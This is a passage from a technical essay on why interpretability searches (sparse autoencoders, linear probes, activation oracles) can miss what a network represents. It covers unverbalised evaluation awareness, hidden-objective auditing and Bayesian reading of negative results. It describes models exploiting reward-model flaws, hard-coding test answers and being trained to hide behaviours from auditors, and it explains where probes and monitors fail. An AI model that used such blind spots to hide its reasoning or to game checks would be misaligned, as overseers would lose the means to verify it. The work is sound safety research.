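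This is close to what a search for unnamed outside entities should find, because nobody had put a grader in the conversation. But Anthropic presents the finding as an example and gives no rate, and we can't tell how strong the evidence is without knowing how often the tool mentions graders in ordinary conversations. *White-Box Interpretability* warns that a similar tool used on Mythos Preview may make things up, so researchers relied on ideas that recurred across many tokens.

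The dictionary figures from Sonnet 4.5 may also understate the problem in newer models. Stated suspicion of being evaluated appeared more often in Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

### Features that never switch off

Anthropic's search of Sonnet 4.5 found no features for deception or secrecy, but the researchers cautioned that this doesn't settle whether the model has any. Several reasons support this caution, and the clearest follows from the equations.

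As in the case of the probe, suppose that the planner's representation of its server adds a constant vector c to the rest of its activations, g, so that h = g + c. Now take any autoencoder trained on g alone, and change only its constants:

b_enc → b_enc − W_enc c

b_dec → b_dec + c

In the encoder, the two terms with c cancel, so every feature has the same strength as before. The decoder adds c back, so the error is the same too. The best dictionary for a planner that represents its server is therefore also the best dictionary for an otherwise identical planner that doesn't. Giving c its own feature would only increase the loss, because that feature would be active, and penalised, on every input.

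The usual quality check, the fraction of variance explained, can't detect this because it compares two errors and c cancels out of both. Inspecting b_dec directly doesn't help much, because it mixes c with everything else, as the average activations do. Even if the strength of the server representation varied between 4 and 5, most of it would still go into the constant, and at best a weak feature would track the rest.

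With a language model, the engineer can partly solve this problem by training the autoencoder on ordinary conversation as well as PDDL files. A feature for "this is a benchmark puzzle" is then no longer always on and can get its own entry. That won't help with facts that hold in every conversation, such as who made the model. A grid planner has no ordinary conversation to add, but the engineer can compare snapshots, as Anthropic did. If the planner began to represent its server halfway through training, its average activations on the same problems would shift. Everything else it learned in that period would shift them too, so the engineer would have to work out which part of the shift concerned the server.

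### Features that merge or break up

Suppose that shelves come back late on the slow picker's days and never otherwise. The planner might represent late shelves and the picker as two directions at right angles that are always equally strong. When both have strength 1, two separate features incur a total penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the activations just as well with a penalty of about 1.41λ, so training will push the autoencoder toward it. The engineer would look at that feature's strongest examples, see late shelves in all of them and label it "late shelves", which are already part of the supplied world model.

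To separate the two, the engineer would need to add problems in which shelves are late for some other reason. But somebody has to suspect the picker before making such problems, and a dictionary was supposed to make that suspicion unnecessary.

The penalty can also distort a general feature that has a more specific version. Whenever "shelf 3 is late" is true, "some shelf is late" is also true. Training can build the general direction into the specific feature and leave the general feature inactive whenever shelf 3 is late, so that one feature is active instead of two. Researchers call this feature absorption. In a related problem, feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides one general feature into many narrow ones. A planner's representation of "someone is checking this schedule" could be split across entries for the month-end report, the Monday acceptance run and schedules with a new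 shelf layout, each with a label that looks harmless.

He and colleagues suspect that absorption and splitting affect their Qwen3 dictionaries, though they didn't measure either. For the outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens, the dictionary with 65,000 features recovered the model's performance less reliably than the one with 16,000, at the same number of active features. If they are right about the cause, a company that chose a bigger dictionary to make its search more thorough could make it more fragmented instead.

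### Rare features and leftovers

A sparse autoencoder can't learn a feature that is never active in its training data. If the planner represents the manager only after two rejected schedules in a row, and the saved states include no such case, the dictionary will have no entry for the manager. Even a feature that is active in 20 of two million states has little effect on the average loss, and it competes for dictionary entries with features that matter on every shift.

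The Qwen3 dictionaries have this kind of gap. He and colleagues studied models tuned to follow instructions, but trained the autoencoders only on educational web pages. Features that matter mainly in conversation with a user may therefore be missing or poorly learned. The evaluation data came from the same collection of web pages, so good scores wouldn't reveal the gap. The same problem would arise in the warehouse if the dictionary were trained and tested only on ordinary shifts.

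Every reconstruction also loses some information. Suppose the planner has 512 activations per layer and the autoencoder explains 90% of their variance. The missing 10% equals the variance of about 51 average directions, and representing the fire inspector might take only one. The loss also depends on the layer. In the smallest Qwen3 model, reconstructions of the main activations preserved performance well in the first two layers, did markedly worse in roughly the third to fifth, and then gradually improved.

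Running the planner on reconstructed activations tests whether its task depends on what the autoencoder left out, h − ĥ. If the planner still delivers every order, nothing essential to delivery was missing. But confinement also excludes knowledge that the planner doesn't use, and losing that knowledge wouldn't affect deliveries. A linear probe fitted to h − ĥ is a more direct check, though it works only for entities that somebody has already named. If the staff rota can be recovered from h − ĥ, the dictionary has missed the picker.

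### Guessing what a feature stands for

An engineer could overlook the right feature even if the dictionary contained it. Researchers studying Sonnet 4.5 had readable text to examine, along with the words that each feature promoted. For instance, the feature labelled "machine-generated text" makes the model more likely to write "lorem", the first word of a standard passage of placeholder Latin. With the grid planner, the engineer has only states and moves to examine. For a feature that represents the fire inspector, the engineer would see floor plans in which all the robots have stopped, and would probably label it "robots stopped".

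A high score for a label doesn't remove this problem, because other labels may also fit the examples. "Robots stopped" could predict the feature's strength perfectly on new states if the robots never stop for any other reason.

Reading neurons directly, without a dictionary, might avoid some of these failures. Researchers turned to autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to many unrelated concepts, but *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If that is also true of a small planner, which nobody appears to have tested, the engineer could list examples for each neuron. There would be no reconstruction error, and no sparsity penalty to merge the picker with the late shelves. A neuron that stood for the server would be visible as one with the same value on every problem,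 but the engineer still couldn't tell what it meant, because it would never be off.

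## How often do these methods miss something known to be there?

If an engineer searches a planner for the manager and finds nothing, the planner may not represent the manager, or the search may have missed it. To learn how often a method misses things, the engineer has to test it on networks known to represent the thing being searched for. Such a test is called a positive control, and the share of cases the method detects is its sensitivity. Nobody appears to have run a positive control for an outside entity in a planner. The available results come from a network that learned a board game and from language models, including model organisms, which researchers train to have a known property.

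### Othello-GPT and the wrong colours

Othello-GPT resembles a narrow planner because it learned only from a formal game. It was trained to predict moves in 20 million random legal games, written as lists of moves, without any picture of the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues found in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) that its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, so it very probably kept track of the pieces somehow.

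Li and colleagues probed the activations for whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% that probes got wrong on a network with random weights. Small nonlinear probes got as few as 1.7% wrong. They concluded that any representation of the board did not have a simple linear form. An engineer who had only linear probes and compared them with a randomised network, as is usually advised, might have concluded that there was hardly any representation of the board.

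Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. Black and white take turns in Othello, and the network predicts moves for both. They labelled each piece "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it was, instead of "black" or "white". With these labels, the best linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, up from 75.0%.

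Some arithmetic explains the failure. Write m for the owner of a piece (+1 for "mine", −1 for "yours") and t for the turn (+1 for black, −1 for white). The colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = m × t

A linear probe that reads m and t computes a·m + b·t + k and outputs "black" if the total is positive. A piece is black when m and t are both 1 or both −1, so a + b + k and −a − b + k would both have to be positive. Adding them gives 2k > 0. The same addition for white pieces gives 2k < 0, so no values of a, b and k work for both colours. About 53% of squares are empty on average. A probe that labelled every empty square correctly and guessed the colour of every piece would get about 76% right, which is close to what the probes scored with the old labels.

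The network also uses the relabelled directions. When Nanda and colleagues pushed the activations towards "mine" or "yours" for one square, the network's predictions of legal moves on the altered board contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the push. The board had been linearly readable even before the relabelling. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports accuracies between 90.8% and 99.5% with the new labels, depending on the layer, and a linear probe worked even on a single-layer version of the network.

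### A language model that marks the tests it recognises

Anyone can work out the colour of a piece from the list of moves, but no one can work out evaluation awareness this way, because neither the prompt nor its source shows whether a model recognised that particular prompt as a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, to supply the label itself by putting a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognises a test and leaving the sign out otherwise. The trained model's written reasoning rarely mentions testing.

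In the main set-up, a system prompt tells the model that it belongs to a fictional series of models with this habit. The sign then appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and in 14.8% of answers to requests from WildChat. When the system prompt added that this was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every benchmark. When it said instead that this was an evaluation, the rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 5.0% to 94.3%. The sign therefore depends on what the model is told about its situation, not only on the layout of the question.

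The sign labels some kinds of recognition much better than others. On prompts where the original Qwen model's reasoning included a remark that the prompt looked like a test question, the trained model used the sign 72.4% of the time, compared with 16.5% on other prompts. But on prompts where the original model's reasoning included a remark that the user was probably trying to evaluate it, the trained model used the sign only 10.6% of the time, compared with 23.7% on the remaining prompts. An answer without the sign is therefore weak evidence that the model took the request at face value.

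Donnelly and colleagues tried to predict the sign from activations with three methods. They read the activations at eleven positions, from the first token of the user's message to a little way into the answer, always before any sign appeared.

Ten of their detectors were linear probes. Four were differences in mean activations between sentences about tests and sentences about ordinary use, including sixteen pairs of the kind Heidari and colleagues used. The other six used the original model's reasoning. Another language model marked the sentences that mentioned a test, and the researchers trained the probes to distinguish activations just before those sentences from activations just before similar sentences that did not mention one.

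The Jacobian Lens estimates which words an activation is pushing the model towards. Normally an activation has to pass through all the later layers before it affects the output. The lens replaces those layers with a single matrix, J, which describes how a small change in the activation changes the last layer's activations, averaged over many prompts and positions. Its reading of an activation h is

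lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the vector, W_U is the model's matrix for turning final activations into token scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The researchers then added up the probabilities of the words in a list. Their 22 readouts used different lists and combinations of lists. The best one subtracted the total probability of words like "deployed", "customer" and "genuine" from that of words like "benchmark", "graded" and "simulated".

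The researchers tested the Activation Oracle, the kind of tool Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6, by inserting an activation into the first layer of a fine-tuned copy of the model and asking the copy whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. The final score was the difference between the copy's scores for the two answers.

All three methods did best just before the model began its reasoning. The table gives the AUROC at that point for each method's best version, on the four benchmarks with enough examples both with and without the sign. BBH is a collection of reasoning problems. EvalAwareBench contains harmful requests with added hints that the model is being tested, and Triggers contains harmful agent tasks with similar hints.

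| Benchmark | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

Even the best median AUROC, 0.717, implies many misses. If the scores with and without the sign follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold with 5% false alarms would catch only about 20% of the recognised tests. On WildChat, where the lens did best, a threshold with the same false-alarm rate would catch a little over a third.

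The medians are also inflated, because the researchers picked the best versions by their scores on these same benchmarks. As a baseline for the probes, they scored twelve neutral directions. The 95th percentile of those scores was 0.692, higher than the best real probe's score.

The BBH scores mean very little because every BBH prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. At the first token of the user's message, the network has processed none of the problem, yet the best probe scores 0.979. The oracle's best readout scores 0.967 there without the system prompt and 0.103 with it, so it separates the two openings well in both cases but in opposite directions. Without BBH, the three medians fall to 0.527, 0.657 and 0.562.

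Unreliable labels may explain some of the misses on EvalAwareBench. The researchers ran 200 of its prompts eight times each, and the share of answers with the sign averaged 11.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points between runs. If the prompt fully determined the outcome, the share wouldn't vary at all. If every answer had the same 11.9% chance of a sign, the standard deviation would be about 2.3 points. Eight runs give only a rough estimate, but it seems to have been largely random which answers got the sign. If so, no detector could predict it well from activations computed before the reasoning began. On BBH the standard deviation was 1.1 points, compared with the 3.4 expected from pure chance, so the prompt mostly determined the outcome there. Donnelly and colleagues treated the stable rates as a reason to use one answer per prompt as the label, but a stable average doesn't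 show that individual labels are stable.

They acknowledge that they studied a single organism, made from one base model with one training recipe, and that the sign is an outward signal, so the model's awareness is not fully hidden. They also fitted every detector on the original model, so that none could learn what the sign meant. This reasonably simulates the position of an engineer who doesn't know the answer, but the later training may have moved the representation. A probe trained on the organism's own signs would help show whether the information was missing from the activations or lay in a different direction.

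### Audits of models with planted objectives

Auditors aren't told what to look for, which makes their task harder than that of Donnelly and colleagues' detectors. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted an objective in a language model that concerns an outside entity, the reward model, which imitates human ratings to score a language model's answers during training. They trained the language model on invented documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws, and it began to exploit the other five as well. This suggests that it had learned to seek high scores from reward models in general, rather than just learning 47 separate habits.

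Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had access to the model and its training data, and all three found the objective by finding the documents about reward models. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and failed. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, but the researchers later showed that an ordinary semantic search of the training data could have worked too. Someone auditing a warehouse planner couldn't rely on such documents, because the planner's order logs contain none about the manager.

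A contest between four teams gives too few results to estimate a miss rate, and it can't be repeated once the teams know the answer. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a public version of the model for testing other tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of human teams. It was tested on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The versions also differed in how the researchers had planted the behaviour and trained the model not to confess it. The investigator had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. Each attempt ended with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

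With chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had weaker training against confession. These tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from demonstrations, and with stronger training against confession they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The best tool, at 58.0%, had a helper model write many different openings for the target to continue, and did not look inside the target.

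The sparse autoencoder clearly helped in one case, on one of the models that were sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing particular laws. With chat alone, the investigator detected this scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts. With the autoencoder, features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16. On the same model, it succeeded 14 times with Activation Oracles and 15 times with a tool that wrote part of the model's reply.

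In another planted behaviour, the model gave Anthropic researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that used activations helped the investigator find this. However, when a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. One likely reason for the misses is that the sparse autoencoder and the oracle worked from activations on 50 generic prompts. If none of those prompts came from an Anthropic researcher, the relevant feature may never have been active.

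Sometimes the tool found useful evidence but the investigator failed to follow it up. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might have pursued the hint. The success rates therefore reflect the investigator's skill as well as the tool's usefulness. They may also be too optimistic for properties that nobody planted, since Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning can leave traces that are unusually easy to read.

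### Testing the test

Researchers can also find the right feature and then wrongly reject it, because the experiment that was supposed to confirm it isn't sensitive enough. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures this for a common experiment on sparse autoencoder features, using two layers in each of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Each feature was linked to a token that tended to follow when the feature was active. The experiment subtracted the feature from the activations and compared the damage to predictions of that token with the damage elsewhere:

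S = (ΔL_C − ΔL_¬C) / SE

ΔL_C is the increase in prediction error where the linked token comes next, ΔL_¬C is the increase everywhere else, and SE is the standard error of the difference. A feature passed if S was above 1.96 and removing it made predictions of the linked token worse.

The positive control replaced the feature with a direction calculated from the model's equations to influence the token. The experiment should nearly always detect such a direction. It did so in 79% and 100% of cases at the smaller model's two layers, but in only 55% and 7% at the larger model's two layers. The pooled rate across all four layers is about 61%.

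At the layer with the 7% rate, removing the calculated direction usually did less damage to the linked token than to other predictions. The control itself had failed, so the 7% doesn't mean that the experiment missed 93% of real effects. The study therefore relies on the smaller model, where the rate was 90%. However, it used the same score to choose the valid layers and to measure the success rate there, so 90% is probably a bit high.

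Of the real features that the study could test, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control features that were active about as often. When the researchers switched on the failed features where they were normally silent, instead of removing them, 100 of the 222 had the expected effect. So if an engineer subtracts the slow picker's feature and sees no change in the schedules, the planner may still use it.

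### Causes of misses, and what they mean for a narrow planner

A planner trained only on simulated shifts or order logs would suffer more from some of these problems than a language model does.

Wrong labels are likely to be a bigger problem for a narrow planner than for a language model. A language model learned from human text, so its features often match human words, and when they don't, its writing may give a clue. A narrow planner develops whatever variables help it schedule robots. Suppose there are two pickers, and the planner represents whether yesterday's picker was the slow one and whether the picker has changed since. The engineer's label, "the slow picker is on duty today", combines those two facts, just as a piece's colour in Othello combines whose piece it is with whose turn it is, so a linear probe could fail completely. Othello-GPT also represents which pieces the latest move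 flipped, and a probe for this reached an F1 of 97 out of 100. Nanda and colleagues had not expected this and found it only because they tried that label.

Choosing the wrong layer or position should matter less. On WildChat, Donnelly and colleagues' best probe scored 0.794 just before the reasoning, 0.506 a quarter of the way through it, and 0.677 at the end. A small planner has few layers and no long written reasoning, so the engineer can try every combination of layer and position, as long as there is separate data for the final score. Trying them all wouldn't help with a representation that appears only at rare moments, like the one Jeon and colleagues found just before collisions.

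Nonlinear encoding is hard to demonstrate, and none of the known cases is a clear example. The encoding of the Othello board turned out to be linear under better labels, and the gap between linear and nonlinear probes in Arghal and colleagues' grid mazes came at least partly from the design of the linear probe. The engineer can generate as many labelled states as a nonlinear probe needs for anything inside the supplied world model, but labels for outside entities are much scarcer. A year of staff rotas gives a few hundred independent days, which a flexible probe could memorise.

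Failure to transfer should be a milder problem, at least for entities that vary. The warehouse engineer can avoid most of it by fitting the probe for the slow picker on the planner itself, with real rotas as labels, though each retrained planner will need a new probe. Donnelly and colleagues, by contrast, had to take their probes from another version of the model and, in some cases, from sentences written for the purpose. The direction from the sixteen sentence pairs scored 0.477 as a detector on WildChat, slightly worse than guessing, even though adding it to the activations raised the rate of section signs there from 14.8% to 37.5% and adding its opposite lowered the rate to 0.9%. A direction can evidently change a behaviour without being the one that normally causes it, so successful steering doesn't validate a probe.

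A lack of test data is the worst problem for a narrow planner. In the Pythia study, 191 of the 600 selected features were untestable because their tokens were too rare in the test data. For 118 of them the token was "send", as in "Townsend", which appeared 140 times in a single article in the selection data and never in the test data. Counting the untestable features as failures would lower the pass rate from 45% to 31%, even though those features were never tested. Researchers can often fill such a gap for a language model by writing more text, but they can't add a different server or an attentive manager to a grid. In a report on a grid planner, both would belong under "untestable" rather than "not found".

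## How much should finding nothing change our confidence?

An engineer who has searched a planner for the manager and found nothing can use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely it is that the planner represents the manager. The calculation requires the probability before the search, the method's sensitivity, and its false-alarm rate, which is how often it reports the manager in a planner that doesn't represent one. Nobody appears to have measured these for an outside entity in a confined planner, so the numbers below are illustrative except where they come from a named study.

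### The arithmetic of a negative result

Write p for the prior probability, s for the sensitivity and f for the false-alarm rate. After a negative result, the probability is

P(present | nothing found) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose the prior probability p is 0.30 and the false-positive rate f is 5%. Of 1,000 planners, 300 then represent the manager. A method with 90% sensitivity misses 30 of the 300 and correctly finds nothing in 665 of the other 700. So 30 of its 695 negative results are wrong, and finding nothing lowers the probability that a planner represents the manager from 0.30 to about 0.04. A method with 30% sensitivity misses 210 planners, so 210 of its 875 negative results are wrong. The probability falls only to 0.24, and the engineer learns very little from finding nothing.

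Studies usually report an AUROC instead of a sensitivity. If the scores with and without the property follow bell curves of equal width, with centres d standard deviations apart, then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)  and  s = Φ(d − 1.645)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and 1.645 is the threshold that gives 5% false alarms. The best linear probe that Donnelly and colleagues tested on unspoken evaluation awareness had a median AUROC of 0.661, which gives d ≈ 0.59 and a sensitivity of about 15%. A negative result from such a probe lowers a prior probability of 0.30 only to 0.28.

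That calculation is for a single reading, which is what the engineer has when asking whether the planner recognised last night's acceptance test. Pooling many readings can raise the sensitivity considerably. Suppose 25 problems come from the same shift, so the right answer is the same for all of them. If the errors are independent, averaging the 25 scores multiplies d by 5, and the sensitivity rises to about 90%. But if half of the variance in the scores is common to the whole shift, averaging can't remove that half, and the sensitivity stays below about 21% however many problems the engineer adds. Pooling also can't help where the probe has no signal, and it was at chance on two of the four benchmarks behind the 0.661.

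An engineer with a staff rota can also pool evidence by labelling many shifts and computing the AUROC across them. With 100 independent examples of each kind, an AUROC of 0.661 would be about four standard errors above 0.5. That would be a clear positive result about the planner, even though the same probe gives little evidence about any one shift.

Three independent tests with 50% sensitivity would all miss the manager 12.5% of the time, so three negative results lower the probability from 0.30 to about 0.06. If the tests always fail together, the second and third add no information and the probability stays at 0.18. This could easily happen if the planner represents the manager only after a rejected schedule and all three probes are applied to ordinary shifts.

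The engineer usually won't know whether the tests share a blind spot, and this uncertainty limits how much any number of negative results can lower the probability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that no available method can detect the manager. Then even if the methods are otherwise perfect, they miss 60 of the 300 planners, and the probability can't fall below about 0.08.

### Two activations with the same score

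Proving absence is much harder than becoming more confident of it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) shows why with a short argument. If a probe gives two inputs different scores, the network must represent them differently, but it may also do so when the scores are the same, because a probe can give different representations the same score. A probe can therefore prove that a distinction is absent only where it preserves all the information in the representation it reads.

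A linear probe loses almost everything. Take a layer with just two activations and a probe with weights (1, 2). A problem from a shift with the manager on duty gives the activations (4, 1), and a problem from a shift without the manager gives (2, 2). The scores are

1·4 + 2·1 = 6  and  1·2 + 2·2 = 6

The two representations differ, but the probe gives them the same score. The engineer could add any multiple of (−2, 1) to the activations without changing that score. A layer with 512 activations has 511 independent directions like this.

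The argument is correct but doesn't fully reflect how engineers use probes. They fit the weights to the labels, so a failure counts against every linear readout the fit could have found. Even so, a search over linear readouts can miss a distinction completely, as happened with the colours of the Othello pieces. *Excess Separability* (2026), summarising a survey of probing by Belinkov, describes a negative result as weak evidence of absence, because it shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at the chosen extraction point.

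An engineer could avoid merging by saving all 512 activations, but two different order lists will almost always produce different activations, whether or not the planner represents the manager. The strict test would therefore establish absence only when the activations are identical. The surest way to make them identical is to give a deterministic planner identical inputs, but then the problem file proves the absence without the probe.

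A model may also be trained, on purpose or as a side effect, so that its activations mislead a probe.

### A floor and a ceiling for every probe score

A low score can also reflect the data instead of the network. A network with fixed weights and no random steps computes its activations from its input, so the activations can't contain more information than the input about anything that varies from one input to the next. This is the data-processing inequality. With MI for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, it reads

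MI(T; H) ≤ MI(T; I)

Here T is the property of interest, H the activations and I the full input.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* concludes from this that a language model's activations for a sentence can't contain more information about its grammar than the sentence does. They almost certainly don't contain less either, since two different sentences practically never produce identical activations. If "represents" meant "contains information about", a network would represent everything that anyone could work out from its input. Under that definition, a planner that received the order logs would represent the slow picker even if it had random weights. Confinement therefore can't sensibly mean the absence of information in this sense. A probe measures how easily a simple readout can extract the information, which is a matter of degree.

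Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns the inequality into a scale for probe scores. The scores are R² values: 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The researcher chooses a restricted part of the input, O, that gives the answer away without any interesting computation. In the warehouse, O might be the hour and the weekday. The scale is then

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

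ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

headroom = ceiling − floor

share of headroom recovered = (R² − floor) / headroom

Var(T | O) is the variance of T that remains once O is known, and E is the average over inputs. The floor is the best score possible from O alone, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the whole input. Garg proves that no probe can beat the ceiling. The best prediction of T from the input I is the average of T given I, which has a mean squared error of E[Var(T | I)]. A probe reads activations computed from the input, so it is also predicting T from the input, and its error can't be smaller.

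Suppose that for the slow picker the floor is 0.30, the ceiling is 0.50 and the probe scores 0.45. The probe has then recovered three quarters of what the input adds to the calendar, even though its raw score looks mediocre.

#### A falling score and an intact representation

Garg tested the scale on small transformers trained to do meta-analysis, which means combining the results of many studies into one estimate. The network receives 32 studies, each with a reported effect xᵢ and a sampling variance σᵢ². It doesn't receive τ², the amount by which the true effects differ between studies, though it needs τ² to weight the studies correctly. The probe's target is the logarithm of the studies' total precision:

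T = log Σ 1 / (σᵢ² + τ²)

O contains only the sampling variances. The full input also contains the reported effects, and their scatter gives a clue to τ². Garg wrote the process that generates the data and can therefore compute the floor and ceiling almost exactly instead of estimating them.

When Garg switched to much noisier studies, the probe's score for the largest network fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because those studies contained less information about τ². The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 0.78 of the gap between floor and ceiling before the switch and 0.82 after it. Someone who saw only the lower score and the network's prediction error, which rose at least twelvefold, would probably conclude that the representation had broken down.

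The network still coped less well with the noisy data. Its error there was more than twice that of an ideal estimator that knows τ², whereas on the original data it was within 3% of the ideal estimator's. Some of that gap is unavoidable because the network has to guess τ², but the network may also have made worse use of a representation that was still good.

Headroom can disappear because the floor rises or because the ceiling falls. In the warehouse, the floor would rise to the ceiling if the slow picker started working every Tuesday and no other day, since the weekday alone would then predict when the picker is working. The ceiling would fall if the company instead installed a buffer that returned every shelf after exactly ten ticks, since the input would then reveal nothing about the picker beyond what the calendar does. In the meta-analysis, headroom was missing mostly for the second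 reason.

#### Published probes on the new scale

Garg also computed floors for four well-known studies of language models and Othello-GPT, using simple descriptions of the input, such as short strings of letters in a place name. The ceiling is exactly 1 for Othello because the moves determine the board. Garg couldn't estimate the ceiling for the other studies, so set it to 1. The table gives R² for places and accuracy for the rest.

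| What the probe reads | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide, Llama-2 70B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Location of places in New York City, Llama-2 70B | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Truth of Spanish–English translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
| Age of a chatbot's user | 0.98 | 0.98 | 11% |
| Othello pieces as black or white, linear probe | 0.80 | 0.74 | below the floor |
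| Othello pieces as mine or yours, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |

These shares are approximate. Setting the ceiling to 1 makes them too low, while the current floors make them too high, because a better readout of the same descriptions would raise the floors.

For places worldwide, spelling explains only part of the probe's score, so the model clearly adds information beyond it. For New York City, borough names and numbers in the text do as well as the probe, within the margin of error, so the score is no evidence that the model has an internal street map.

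The user's age is the closest of these to an outside entity, because the user is a real person talking to the model. The original study took the probe's accuracy as evidence that the model represents its user. However, the language models GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had written the conversations to reveal the user's age, and a classifier that only counts words and letter strings does as well as the probe. Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out that the model represents the user. An engineer who trains a probe for the manager on messages that sound like the manager will have the same problem.

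The Othello rows show that a low score can mislead. The floor of 0.80 is the score from a record of who placed each disc, ignoring later flips. The linear probe for black and white scores lower, so it gives no evidence that the network works out flips. But the probe for "mine" and "yours" shows that it does. A score below the floor therefore doesn't show that the information is absent from the network.

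### When the input carries nothing about the operators

Now suppose the company generates every problem from its supplied world model, using a random number generator that has no connection with the staff. The engineer probes for whether the manager or a deputy is on duty. Knowing the whole problem doesn't reduce the uncertainty about who is on duty, so Var(T | I) equals Var(T) and the ceiling is 0. The floor is also 0, so the share of headroom recovered is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

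As in the case of the manager's holiday, no probe can do better than guessing, so the probe's sensitivity (s) equals its false-alarm rate (f). With s = f = 5%, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.30 after the negative result, the same as before it.

The weights may still hold a lot of information. Suppose the company trained the planner on a year of the manager's ratings before switching to generated problems, and the planner learned to keep robots away from the break room because the manager disliked having them there. That preference is now the same for every problem, and a probe can't read facts that never vary. The ceiling doesn't rule out such a preference, since it limits only what one fixed network's activations can reveal about differences between inputs. The calculation takes the weights as given, along with any information they carry from training. If the engineer compared many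 planners trained under different managers, the weights would count as available information, and the ceiling could be well above 0.

A ceiling of 0 is still useful. If nothing in the problem depends on who is on duty, and the planner has no other input, then no schedule can depend on who is on duty either, whatever the weights contain. The engineer can guarantee this by checking the input, without inspecting the network. The guarantee covers only facts that change after training, not general knowledge that managers exist.

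The ceiling is also easier to determine for generated problems than for real ones. With real order logs, the engineer has to estimate it by training the strongest available predictors on the raw input. If none of them can predict the staff rota, the ceiling may be 0, or the predictors may have missed something. In Garg's two test cases with known answers, the estimates were close to the exact values, but those cases were simple and the estimators received features designed for the task. A conclusion that the logs contain nothing about the staff is also a negative result, and needs the same scrutiny as one from a probe.

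### What makes a negative result stronger

#### A list written in advance

Before looking at any scores, the engineer should list the entities, the source of the labels, the layers, the inputs and the threshold for a detection. Otherwise it is too easy to dismiss a faint signal for the manager as a signal for evenings, or to report only the entities with clean results. Garg similarly recommends choosing T, O and I before seeing the probe's results. Writing the list also reveals entities with no headroom or no variation, which belong under "untestable" from the start.

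Some searches can't succeed at any feasible size, and a short calculation can show this early. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes six ways in which measurements inside language models produced believable but wrong numbers. In one experiment on Llama 3.1, the uncertainty interval for a ratio ran from −2.3 to 4.9. An afternoon's calculation from saved data avoided a pointless run by showing that no feasible number of extra examples would fix this, because the model was already refusing nearly all of the requests and its refusals had almost no room to increase.

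#### Positive controls in the same place

A positive control is useful only if it uses the same layer, position and type of input as the search. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the direction for refusing a request in the model OLMo 3 lay within a small set of directions for moral content, by measuring how much of it fell within that set. The positive controls were directions already known to be moral, each left out of the set when it was measured. At the token where the model decides whether to refuse, they scored between 0.40 and 0.47, but 5% of random directions scored above 0.557.

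With that threshold, the method would have missed every known case. If a method has zero sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate, finding nothing slightly raises the probability that something is there, from 0.30 to 0.31. The activations at the decision token vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, so random directions overlap with almost any set. The control worked properly at other tokens in the same model, so an engineer who had checked the method elsewhere in the network would have had no warning.

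#### Enough data

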